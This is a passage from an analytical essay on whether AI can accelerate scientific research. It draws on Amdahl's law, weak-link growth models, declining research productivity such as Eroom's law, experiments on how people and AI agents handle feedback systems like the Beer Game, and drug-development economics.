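| 99% | 1.1 years (9.2) | 10 weeks (50) | 5 weeks (100) |

If thinking takes up half of a ten-year research programme, replacing AI that thinks 10 times as fast as people with AI that thinks 100 times as fast saves less than six months. Even with the faster AI, a tenfold speed-up of the whole programme, like the one Amodei expects for biology, would require thinking to have taken up about 91% of the time before AI was used.

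The formula leaves out two things that favour Amodei. It holds the number of experiments fixed, but a better thinker might need fewer. If AI made the thinking instant and also halved the number of experiments needed by choosing them better, the programme in the top row would take two and a half years instead of five. The formula also covers only a single chain of dependent steps. A field that can run ten times as many projects at once will get more results, even if each takes as long as before, but it will also need about ten times as much laboratory space.

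Measuring *p* takes more than asking scientists how they spend their day, because only thinking that delays the next step counts. Thinking that a biochemist does while her cells are growing adds no time to the project. A laboratory would need to record how long it waits for decisions before it can run experiments, and how long it waits for experiments to finish before it can make decisions.

### A tenfold limit from human insight

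Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, uses Amdahl's law to explain why Amodei's estimate is five to ten years and not five to ten months. Liang treats a task as a list of decisions. AI can make the routine ones by working out what the person wants from what it has already learned, but a person has to make the novel ones. If the novel share stays the same, a task that is twice as long needs twice as much human effort, however good the AI is at everything else. Liang then supposes that about 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is insight, which has to come in sequence because each new idea builds on the results of the last. Under that assumption, AI can speed up research at most tenfold.

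That limit depends entirely on the 90% figure, for which Liang gives no measurement. If 80% of the work were routine, the limit would be 5, and at 95% it would be 20. Liang calls a tenfold speed-up of the routine work plausible, but as the table shows, that would make the whole programme only 5.3 times as fast, so a century of progress would take 19 years. The programme would become ten times as fast only if the routine work took no time. Liang counts running laboratory tests as routine work, and those take time whether a person or an AI orders them. The model leaves physical work out, as Liang acknowledges, so for biology the limit may well be lower than ten.

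But the limit looks too low, because it assumes that people must always supply a fixed share of the insight. Liang concedes that the share of decisions that are novel shrinks as AI learns, and says that the model would most likely fail if AI could learn in the middle of a task. If the chance that a decision is novel were one for the first decision, a half for the second, a third for the third, and so on, a task with 5,000 decisions would include only about nine novel ones, compared with 500 if the share stayed at 10%. Liang also allows that an AI that supplied the insight itself, and thought 100 times as fast as a person, could get through a year of sequential insight in a few days.

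In mathematics, AI already seems to supply some of the insight that research needs. DeBardeleben reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 open problems. Many of the proofs are in a form that a computer can check, and the others may contain errors. Liang's model allows for faster progress where a machine can check the answer, so these results don't refute it, but they make it hard to maintain that frontier research always needs the same share of human insight.

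For other fields, researchers could measure what share of a project's decisions people have to make or correct, and whether that share falls with each new AI system or over the course of a single project.

### Weak links and O-rings

Economists have a similar argument about tasks that are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the others go well. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces it to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model's simplest form, a product requires several tasks, and failure in any one of them ruins it. If each of ten tasks succeeds 90% of the time, the product succeeds 0.9¹⁰ of the time, or 35%. AI that did nine of the tasks perfectly would raise this to 90%, and improving those nine further would have no effect.

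The remaining task now matters more, because perfecting it adds ten percentage points to the project's chance of success, compared with only four when the other nine tasks still failed a tenth of the time. Liang applies the same arithmetic to AI. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. Whether the O-ring model fits a field depends on how often one bad step ruins a whole project. Laboratories could find this out from their records of failed projects.

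Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this kind of reasoning to AI in 2019. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that their work showed that bottlenecks may hold growth back, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Benjamin Jones applied the reasoning to research in 2025. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), he argued that the steps that are hard to improve limit how much AI can add to the production of ideas.

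Jones and Tonetti give a formula for how much output would rise if machines did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share *x* of all costs, output is multiplied by:

(1/(1 − *x*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is close to zero, extra output from one task is nearly useless without more of the others. When σ is 1 or more, no task is essential, and doing even one infinitely well would make output infinite. At σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to 1/(1 − *x*), the same as Amdahl's limit. Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3 and assign roughly a third of the economy's work to cognitive labour. With their value of σ, if AI did a third of the economy's work infinitely well, total output would rise by a little less than a fifth.

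Applied to research, the formula multiplies output by these amounts:

| Share of research costs that AI takes over | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

If AI takes over tasks that account for 90% of costs, the formula's result ranges from less than 3 to 1,000, depending on σ. Jones and Tonetti base their value of σ on estimates of how easily machines replace workers across whole industries, which mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates don't measure how well extra thinking can replace laboratory experiments. *GATE* (2025), another model of AI and growth, also uses one fixed number for how human and AI labour combine, and describes this as a simplification because the relationship probably changes over time. The formula also assumes that people whose work AI takes over don't move to other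 tasks. If they went to help in the laboratory, output would rise further.

One way to measure σ is to look at spending. When σ is below 1 and something becomes much cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their money on it, because they soon run short of the other things they need to use with it. Jones and Tonetti find this pattern with computers, whose share of income in American business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even as computing power grew enormously. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive, because she still has to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test. If AI reasoning keeps getting cheaper and laboratories spend a falling share of their budgets on it, that will be good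 evidence that weak links limit research too.

### Removing the links one after another

Weak links can hold growth back for a long time, but not necessarily forever. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines did 95% of all tasks infinitely well but could never do the other 5%, output would rise to about 3.6 times its old level, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. If machines could eventually do every task, growth would explode.

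How soon this happens depends on how fast machines improve. If they improve as they have in American business since 1950, yearly growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If they all improve as fast as machines in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Real incomes can't be infinite, so the model must fail before that point. Its numbers are also preliminary. Jones and Tonetti estimated how much automation had already taken place by asking ChatGPT, a measurement they call heroic.

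Some people expect the weak links to disappear sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Charles Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

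As in the O-ring model, solving one problem in research could make it more worthwhile to solve the next. For example, a programme might take ten years, half of it thinking and half laboratory work. If AI made the thinking instant, the programme would take five years. If AI then helped engineers build robots that did the laboratory work five times as fast, it would take one. Instant thinking would only double the speed, but the robots would then multiply it by five, because only laboratory work would remain.

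Some physical bottlenecks have already eased a great deal. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude. It also describes automated laboratories that let software order an experiment, read the result and choose the next one.

The time AI saves also depends on whether the steps it automates are consecutive. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps. A person has to take over only once if AI does the first five of ten steps, but repeatedly if it does every other step. A firm may therefore give AI a step that people do better, to avoid extra handovers. Demirer and colleagues find that AI is indeed more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. So an automated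 laboratory that designs, runs and analyses experiments might save much more time than three separate tools for those jobs.

Other links look much harder to remove. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a crop trial needs a growing season, and a treatment for a chronic disease needs years of follow-up. Trials also need volunteers, and AI could make them scarcer, because the more precisely it matches treatments to patients, the fewer patients are suitable for each trial. Old medical records can't fully replace trials, because the correlations in them may not hold for a new treatment.

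The best sign that automation is removing the links would be a steady fall in the time automated laboratories take to get from one experiment to the next. The slowest step matters most, because if it doesn't speed up, faster robots at the other steps will soon stop helping.

### What runs short next

DeBardeleben expects cheap reasoning to leave science short of well-chosen questions, experiments, checked results and responsible institutions. He raises the objection that choosing questions and checking results also involve reasoning, so AI should make them cheaper too. He replies that reasoning still can't supply missing measurements or an institution's authority.

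That answer is convincing about measurements but less so about authority, because institutions can choose to change their rules or delegate decisions. On choosing questions, DeBardeleben cites a study of a system that generated hypotheses by linking concepts for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took it further from where it had started, although it kept finding new links between them. He suggests that an experiment might at some point be more useful than another round of thinking. But the stall may be a weakness of that one system, and a better one might avoid it.

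He expects fields that need only computers to move first, and says that in mathematics, checking and absorbing results is already becoming the bottleneck. To find the bottleneck in any organisation, he suggests looking for the stage that produces work faster than the next stage can handle it. A growing queue of finished proofs would point to a shortage of reviewers, and a growing queue of proposed experiments to a shortage of laboratories. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every human workday, but DeBardeleben warns that this doesn't necessarily mean three times as much scientific progress.

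In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy estimates how much AI could speed up different fields. He divides what slows a field down into deep intelligence, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and money, and verification and regulation. AI mainly helps with the first two. He thinks these might account for 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, so AI could speed it up about tenfold. In commercial aviation, he thinks AI might help with 30% of the bottleneck, because companies would still have to build prototypes, satisfy regulators and replace fleets. That would limit the speed-up to about 1.4 times. He gives no figure for drugs, but expects that candidates AI designs in hours would still take years to synthesise and test.

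Duraisamy offers these shares for the sake of argument, and warns that they might change once AI passes some threshold. Checking them would mean tracking real projects in each field and recording which of the five things delayed them. The ranking is more believable than the numbers, because it is easier to explain why AI should help mathematics more than aviation than to justify a figure of exactly 30% for aviation.

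### Minds or accumulated tools

Much of this disagreement comes from two views of what has driven progress so far. On one view, the abilities of individual minds are the main limit, so machines that surpass people at most kinds of thinking would cause explosive growth. On the other, progress comes from a huge network of tools, infrastructure, knowledge and institutions. Minds are an important part of that network, but if only they improved, the other parts would still limit progress.

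History gives the second view some support. Human brains have hardly changed in 20,000 years, while nearly all economic growth has come in the last few centuries. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic since about 1950, yet world economic growth fell from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. Duraisamy makes a similar point about AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. It does in seconds what once took an entire PhD, but he guesses that collecting the data behind it took 100,000 years of PhD work.

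This evidence is weaker than it looks. People had to think of the tools, and the number of educated people looking for better ones has grown enormously. Computers took over only a few kinds of thinking, and a weak-link model predicts that this would do little for growth until machines could do most of the rest. So the record is consistent with AI changing the pace of research only slightly, but also with a late jump in pace once machines can do most kinds of thinking.

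A research funder could test the two views more directly by giving some laboratories more AI and similar laboratories better equipment at the same cost, then comparing how many confirmed discoveries each group made.

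## Experiments on people, and on AI, handling interacting variables and feedback

More capable minds would speed up discovery only if humans now handle complex systems badly. Psychologists have tested how well people handle such systems by using small artificial ones in which the experimenter knows the right answer.

### A limit of about four variables

Halford and colleagues (2005), in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, asked 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology or computer science to interpret bar graphs of invented data on everyday topics, such as which cakes people prefer. The participants had experience with this kind of data. They completed a description of each graph by choosing the wording that matched the bars.

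With two variables, the question might be whether people's preference for fresh cake over frozen is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. Adding a third variable, such as icing, changes the question to whether that difference is larger for iced cakes than for plain cakes. With each new variable, the question becomes how the whole previous comparison changes. Each one also doubles the number of bars in a complete bar graph, so a graph of five variables has 32.

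Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. The University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, reported that people made comments on the four-way problems such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford and colleagues conclude that people can relate at most about four variables to one another at once. They compared each four-way interaction with a pair of three-way ones that had the same total number of bars, so the amount of material on the page doesn't explain the drop between them.

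The experiment used interactions because people can't easily solve them in parts. Someone who looks at only three of the four variables can't tell how the fourth changes the pattern. Most tasks outside the laboratory are easier to simplify. *Planning Following Stroke*, which applies Halford's theory to patients, describes two ways around the limit. People can split a task into steps and do them in turn, or they can treat several variables as one, as a driver does when she reads her speed from a dial without thinking about distance and time. *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* gives an example from chemistry, in which chemists call two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom "water". Combining variables hides the details, so the driver can't learn from the dial how her speed depends on distance or time.

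Splitting works very well on the kind of problem that Halford's participants failed to solve. To calculate a five-way interaction, a statistician subtracts the 32 bar heights in pairs, does the same with the 16 results, and continues until one number is left. A spreadsheet does all 31 subtractions instantly.

But she has to know which five variables to put in the spreadsheet. In an invented example, a cell survives only if an odd number of three particular genes are switched on. If a biologist studies any two of these genes while the third is on in half the cells, half the cells survive whether those two are on or off, so both look irrelevant. The pattern appears only when all three are studied together. Human genes form about 1.3 trillion triples, so even an AI would need some way to guess which ones to test.

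### Feedback and delay

Other experiments used fewer variables but let each decision change the conditions for the next one. Sterman (1989), in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, asked 49 people to run the part of a simulated economy that makes capital goods, such as factory machines. The players included MIT students, professional economists and several company presidents. Every two simulated years, each player decided how many machines to order, trying to keep production capacity equal to demand. This was hard because machine makers also need machines, so ordering more raised demand in the short run.

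The screen showed every variable, and players could take as long as they liked. The only unexpected change came in the third period, when orders from the rest of the economy rose from 450 to 500 and stayed there. The best possible response restores balance within five periods and earns a score of 19, where lower is better. The average score was 591, or 31 times the optimum, and still 23 times the optimum without one disastrous game. The best player scored 78. In a typical game, the player responded to a 10% rise in demand by more than tripling capacity, then cut orders to zero and let capacity fall too far, which started a second cycle.

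Sterman found that a simple rule accounts for most of the players' decisions:

orders = replacements + *a*(desired stock − actual stock) + *b*(desired supply line − actual supply line)

If the result is negative, the player orders nothing. The supply line is everything the player has ordered but not yet received, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly the player reacts to each gap. Ignoring the supply line means setting *b* to zero. For example, a shopkeeper needs 12 more crates, and deliveries take three weeks. If she ignores her supply line, she sees the same gap on the shelf each week and orders another 12. By the time the first 12 arrive, 24 more are on their way. In 27 of the 49 games, Sterman found no reliable sign that the player took the supply line into account.

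The rule is sensible in a simpler economy. When Sterman simulated it with the players' average values of *a* and *b*, but without the loop by which orders raise demand, the economy settled quickly. In the full economy, the rules he estimated for about a fifth of the players produced chaos, even though outside demand was constant. This chaos came from the players' decisions, and a player with a better rule would have avoided it, although chaos is usually considered a limit on any intelligence.

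Sterman then tested whether people make the same mistake in a group. In the Beer Game, which MIT developed to teach management students, four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much beer to order from the next one up the chain. Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive, the players may not confer, and only the retailer sees customers' orders. Holding a case costs $0.50 a week, and owing a customer a case costs $1. Customers buy four cases a week until week five, then eight.

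*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) reports results from 11 games with 44 players, after Sterman discarded games with serious bookkeeping errors. The teams' costs averaged ten times those under the ordering rule above, when the rule had well-chosen settings and no more information than the players. Orders swung more widely at each step up the chain, and at the factory they peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. On average, players took about a third of their supply line into account. When Sterman asked them to sketch what customers had ordered, most drew a large rise and then a collapse. They blamed customers for swings they had created themselves, and some refused to believe the real figures.

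Sterman suggests that in markets such as commercial construction, the supply line is spread among competitors who don't know one another's plans. A developer may build too many offices because she doesn't know how many her rivals are building. Greater intelligence would not give her that information. Sterman doesn't think that managers of real firms forget what they have ordered, as players of the game do, but the economy can still show the same booms and busts.

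### Practice without insight

People learn to handle delays when the results come quickly and clearly. Sterman's example is a teenager who drinks too much because alcohol takes time to act, and who gradually learns to allow for the delay. Paich and Sterman (1992), in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, tested whether practice would also help in business. They had 122 students at MIT manage a new product through ten simulated years, setting its price and production capacity each quarter. In the simulation, sales grow as customers tell their friends, then collapse once nearly everyone who wants the product owns one. The students played five times as homework, with no time pressure, and earned bonus points for profit. They could graph any of 19 variables.

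Paich and Sterman compared the students with a naive rule that assumes sales will keep growing at their latest rate, aims for half the market and sets prices 25% above costs. The rule ignores the fact that the market will fill up, but it beat the students in 492 of 565 games. The students' average profit rose from 13% of the rule's in the first game to 63% by the fifth, but it had stopped improving by then.

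The students improved mostly by remembering roughly how large the market had been in earlier games. If they had come to understand the feedback, their results should have improved most in the versions where it was strongest, but Paich and Sterman found no sign of this. In the hardest version, with strong word of mouth and a product that people rarely replace, the students lost $121 million on average, while the rule made $229 million. So even an unintelligent program can beat people at managing a system with feedback, if someone who understands the system wrote it.

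An even simpler task suggests that people often struggle because they are missing an idea. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) showed 173 graduate students a graph of the number of people entering and leaving a department store each minute for half an hour. More people enter than leave until minute 13, and more leave afterwards, so the store is fullest at minute 13. Finding this takes no arithmetic. All the students had studied calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Almost all could say when the most people entered and when the most left, but only 44% could say when the store was fullest and 31% when it was emptiest. A common mistake was to think the store was fullest when arrivals exceeded departures by the most.

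Cronin and colleagues then tried to rule out other explanations in a series of experiments:

- Cutting the data from 30 minutes to 12 did not significantly help, which counts against mental overload.
- Students given a table or a written list did no better than those given a graph, so difficulty with graphs was not the cause.
- Replacing the store with a bathtub or with two cars on a road did not help either.
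- Offering students the chance to leave most of an hour early if they answered correctly made no significant difference. When the experimenter kept telling them which answers were wrong, just over 80% eventually got each of the harder questions right, usually after several attempts.

Some of these groups were small (only 13 people saw the bathtub version), so the experiments could have missed a modest effect. But the task has only one stock and two flows, which is within Halford's limit of four variables, so a larger working memory would not obviously help, though a good explanation of how stocks and flows work might.

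### Radios and microprocessors

These experiments lasted minutes or hours, and most participants were not doing their own jobs. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) instead criticizes the methods of professional scientists. When he began studying programmed cell death, researchers were finding new components of the process almost every week, and he wondered whether this style of research would ever lead to an understanding of the whole. He imagined biologists using it to fix a broken radio. They would collect many identical radios, damage them with metal particles, and note which broken part went with which fault. They would end up with a long list of parts but no idea how to fix the radio, while an engineer with a circuit diagram could fix it quickly. Lazebnik recommends that biologists adopt a formal language as precise as the engineer's.

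In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording treated the MOS 6502, a chip found in early Apple and Atari machines, as if it were a brain. Enthusiasts had already mapped the wiring of its 3,510 transistors so exactly that a simulation could run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall while recording the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording therefore had complete data of the kind neuroscientists don't have for the brain, and they knew what a correct explanation of the chip should look like.

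They first applied an algorithm designed for maps of the brain to the chip's wiring map. It sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip physically has only one. They then disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, because they perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that only that game needed. A careless researcher could wrongly conclude that such a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. None of the methods revealed the cycle that computer science students learn, in which the chip reads an instruction, carries it out on numbers held in small stores, saves the result and repeats.

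Kording (2011) had predicted, in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, that better instruments would move the bottleneck in neuroscience from getting data to interpreting it. The data on the chip were complete and the analysis still failed, so the bottleneck was ideas. This is good evidence for the view that science is short of intelligence. But people invented the missing ideas, and undergraduates can learn them, so the failure does not show that the chip is too complex for human minds.

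A lack of experiments was also part of the problem. Jonas and Kording tested the chip only while it ran whole games, and they say that disabling transistors might have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. An engineer studying an unfamiliar chip would write a short program to make it do that. Nobody can yet make a brain do only one thing at a time. Neuroscientists also lack a complete record of what each connection in a human brain does. The experiment shows that more data would not be enough without better methods, but it can't show that neuroscientists already have enough data.

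### AI in the Beer Game

AI might share these weaknesses, because large language models learn mostly from what people have written. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play all four roles in the Beer Game. They compared the results with those of more than 100 students in 12 Georgia Tech classes who had played under the same conditions.

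Older models did much worse than the students, with costs about twice as high in one set of comparisons. When the agents shared no information, many of these models had costs around ten times the students'. Newer models that reason step by step did better than the students. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cut costs by 33% without any help, and Qwen-3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, cut them by 77%. Giving the agents a budget limit and the right information raised the largest cut to 80%. If the Georgia Tech students' costs exceeded those of a good ordering rule by the same factor as the costs of Sterman's players, an 80% cut would still leave costs at twice the rule's.

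The averages hide large differences between games. Long and colleagues ran each model 30 times with the same instructions and the same customers:

| Model, without extra help | Average cost | Cost of the worst game | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

The reported savings imply that the students' average cost was between about 5,900 and 6,900, depending on which model's savings one uses. So in its worst game, GPT-5 mini did worse than an average student team.

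When Long and colleagues looked more closely at Qwen-3 4B, they found that the retailer ordered nearly the same amounts in every game, but orders varied more at each step up the chain and became more erratic as the weeks passed. A small difference in an early order changed how much stock an agent held, which changed its next order. The researchers tried having each agent answer 10 or 100 times and use its most common answer. This should have removed random errors, but the swings remained. They conclude that the agents lacked a stable way of ordering, and that they overreacted to unfilled orders and neglected beer already on its way, two mistakes that Sterman's players also made.

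Further training on simulated supply chains, with success measured by the cost of the whole chain, made the agents much more reliable. That is encouraging for problems with a good simulator, but nobody has one for a national economy or a whole cell. More data did not always help. The newer models did worse with five weeks of sales history and an analysis of it than with only the current week's sales. The models tested are also well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, which might play more steadily. On this evidence, AI can manage a system with feedback better than people while making some of the same mistakes, and a model's success in one game is a poor guide to how it will do in the next.

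### Notation, computers and colleagues

Scientists rarely have to work the way these players did. They write things down, run simulations and argue with colleagues, and King thinks AI should be compared with that whole arrangement. Halford's result matters much less when people have tools, since 31 subtractions solve the kind of problem that left academics guessing. Similarly, Sterman found good settings for the ordering rule by simulating the Beer Game on a computer, which his players could not do. An economist who wanted to manage such a system would also simulate it.

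The poor performance of Paich and Sterman's students is harder to dismiss, because they had graphs, full records and as much time as they wanted. The graphs and records showed them what had happened, but they couldn't use them to test what would happen if they changed their strategy. A simulation does allow that, but someone has to build it, and a builder who doesn't realise that sales depend on word of mouth will leave that effect out. The computer will then correctly calculate the consequences of the wrong model. The laboratory results are still relevant to science because tools do the calculation once people have chosen the variables and feedback loops, but help much less in choosing them.

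Colleagues can correct such mistakes if at least one of them knows the right answer. That is likely in the department store problem, where nearly half the students found when the store was fullest and could have explained it to the others. It is less likely when almost everyone makes the same error, as most players did when they blamed the customers. People can also learn from their mistakes over time, but mainly where results come back quickly. A biochemist can repeat a failed reaction the next week, but Sterman points out that in parts of the economy, learning from a mistake may take longer than a manager stays in the job.

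All the players were also trying to control a system, whereas a scientist's job is closer to describing how one works. Sterman cites a 1978 experiment in which people practised managing a model of the British economy. They became better at controlling it, but their descriptions of how it worked hardly changed.

The experiments support the claim that unaided people are poor at handling systems with many interactions or delayed feedback, but only weakly support the claim that this holds science back. Jonas and Kording suggest a more direct way to test the second claim, by trying scientific methods on artificial systems whose workings are already known. Researchers could give professional teams a simulated cell with hidden wiring, a fixed number of experiments and all their usual software, and give an AI the same. If the AI found the wiring with far fewer experiments, that would be much better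 evidence that human thinking is a bottleneck than any score in the Beer Game.

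## Statistics on research productivity before and since the spread of AI

Nobody seems to have run that contest between professional teams and an AI, so the nearest substitute is the record of real research. If problems are becoming too hard for human minds, each researcher should be achieving less than researchers used to, and if AI removes that limit, productivity should have begun to recover.

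### How economists measure the decline

Economists usually define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate of the output ÷ effective number of researchers

The output might be a country's income or a crop's yield. The effective number of researchers is total research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so money for equipment counts too. If a seed company once needed 10 researchers to raise yields by 2% a year and now needs 20, its research productivity has halved.

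Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, applied this measure to the US economy and to particular industries and products, and found steep declines:

- In the economy as a whole, research effort has grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s without making incomes grow any faster. Productivity fell by a factor of 41, which means it halved about every 13 years.
- Chipmakers need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of their chips every two years or so.
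- Corn and soybean yields rose fairly steadily between 1969 and 2009, while research on improving the seeds grew more than twentyfold.
- In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer went with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was just over one year.

These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors, so doubling it meant adding 2,300. Doubling a chip with 10 billion transistors means adding 10 billion, over four million times as many. This takes 18 times as many researchers, so each researcher now adds about 240,000 times as many transistors. Percentages make sense for studying economic growth, but a fall in this measure doesn't show that researchers have become less able to solve problems.

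Even with research productivity falling at the economy-wide rate, the US can keep growth steady by doubling its research effort every 13 years. AI could supply the extra effort even if it were no better than people at following complex systems, so an acceleration would not by itself prove that people's limited ability to follow them had been the problem.

### Eroom's law

Drug research has the best-known decline in productivity. Jack Scannell and three other investment analysts reported in 2012 that the number of new drugs reaching the US market per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, as Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* recounts. They called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards in reference to Moore's law, the observation that chips become exponentially more powerful.

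According to Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, a dollar of research contributed about 100 times as much to new drugs in 1950 as in 2010, after adjusting for inflation. This decline happened even though research tools, including those for handling data, improved enormously over the same 60 years. The cost of DNA sequencing fell even faster than the cost of computing, and chemists learned to design drugs on computers and to screen huge numbers of compounds automatically.

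Whether Eroom's law still holds depends on the measure used. US regulators approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010, and have since approved roughly twice as many. Scannell calls this a modest uptick and points out that each of the newer drugs suits fewer patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review covering the 200 largest drug firms and more than 80,000 clinical trials, puts the cost of a new drug above $3.5 billion and describes the recent improvements as transient. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by a biotech investor in The Century of Biology, says the law has continued steadily.

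Figures in Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* suggest that the decline in productivity has slowed but not reversed. The average cost of bringing a drug to market rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, a 2.2-fold increase. Another 15 years of Eroom's law would have multiplied the cost by 3.2, even after adjusting for inflation. Companies' expected return on research recovered to 7.0% in 2025, but it would be only 2.9% without GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes the new obesity treatments. Companies were selling these drugs well before the current wave of AI, so AI can't explain much of the recovery.

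### Rival explanations

Someone who blames the limits of human minds can point to the diseases that benefited after 2010. Scannell says modern genetics has helped most with diseases that have a simple genetic cause, and much less with common diseases in which faults in single genes matter less. So progress came where few variables interact, as we would expect if human limits were the obstacle.

Scannell has a different explanation for the same pattern. When a single gene causes a disease, researchers can often build a good laboratory model of it, such as an animal with the same faulty gene, and a drug that works in the model will probably work in patients. For Alzheimer's disease and many advanced cancers, results in the available models are a poor guide to results in patients. Even a more capable researcher who had to rely on these models would still choose many of the wrong drugs.

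Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, argue that even small changes in a model's accuracy matter a great deal. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a company scores 100 candidate drugs in a laboratory model and picks the best. If the scores and the drugs' true effects both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is *r*, the chosen drug will on average be 2.5*r* standard deviations better than a typical candidate. These are the numbers of candidates the company would have to test to do equally well with worse models:

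| Correlation between model and patients | Candidates needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.4 | about 700 |
| 0.3 | about 40,000 |

A robot that tests candidates 400 times as fast only makes up for a drop in correlation from 0.5 to 0.3. If companies kept moving to diseases with worse models, that could cancel out decades of improvement in their tools.

They had a commercial reason to move. Once a drug's patent expires, equally effective copies often sell for around a tenth of the price. These generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. A new antidepressant therefore has to be better than good ones that cost very little. Scannell and his colleagues call this the "better than the Beatles" problem, since new songs would be hard to sell if the old hits were free and nobody tired of them. The problem reduces the incentive to look for new drugs but doesn't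 make them harder to discover.

A more familiar explanation is that earlier scientists picked the low-hanging fruit. Scannell and Bosley object that people who say this rarely define which discoveries were easy, and often judge difficulty by how much the research cost, which makes the argument circular. They also think it underrates the difficulty of the early discoveries. Researchers had found twenty classes of antibiotics by 1962 and have found only a handful since, but cheap generics had left companies little reason to look for more. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) reports that machine learning models have recently found compounds that attack bacteria in entirely new ways, so there was evidently more to find. The explanation is more convincing for chips, whose parts can't shrink below the size of an atom.

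Regulation and the cost of trials also affect research productivity. In the 1950s and 1960s doctors experimented on patients in ways that would horrify people today, and Scannell thinks this may have been extremely productive. The Century of Biology cites George Yancopoulos, a co-founder of the drug company Regeneron, who says a trial cost $10,000 per patient when the company began in 1988 and can now cost $500,000. General inflation explains less than a threefold rise. The essay also cites a 2024 report for the US health department, which estimates that research before human trials accounts for only 7% of direct spending on a drug. If AI made that research free, the direct cost would fall by 7%, unless the drugs it found were also less likely to fail in trials. The investor thinks they could be, because drugs whose mechanism has genetic support are already two to three times as likely to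 succeed.

When incentives are badly designed, researchers can keep using methods they know are poor because nobody has enough reason to improve them. A company that pays for a better disease model gets only part of the benefit, because rivals can copy a mechanism once a trial proves that it works. Scannell says that around 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018, based on models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

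Benjamin Jones's 2009 "burden of knowledge" argument comes closest to locating the problem in the human mind. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have to learn more before they can contribute, so they start later, specialise more narrowly and need more collaborators. Jones found all three trends in records of US inventors from the last quarter of the 20th century. Their age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years a decade, and their teams grew by about 17% a decade. But this is a limit on how fast people learn, and it would apply even in a field whose variables never interacted. AI trained on the existing literature might ease it without being any better at complex systems.

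### A test for cognitive limits

These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things:

| Main cause of the decline | What should follow | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
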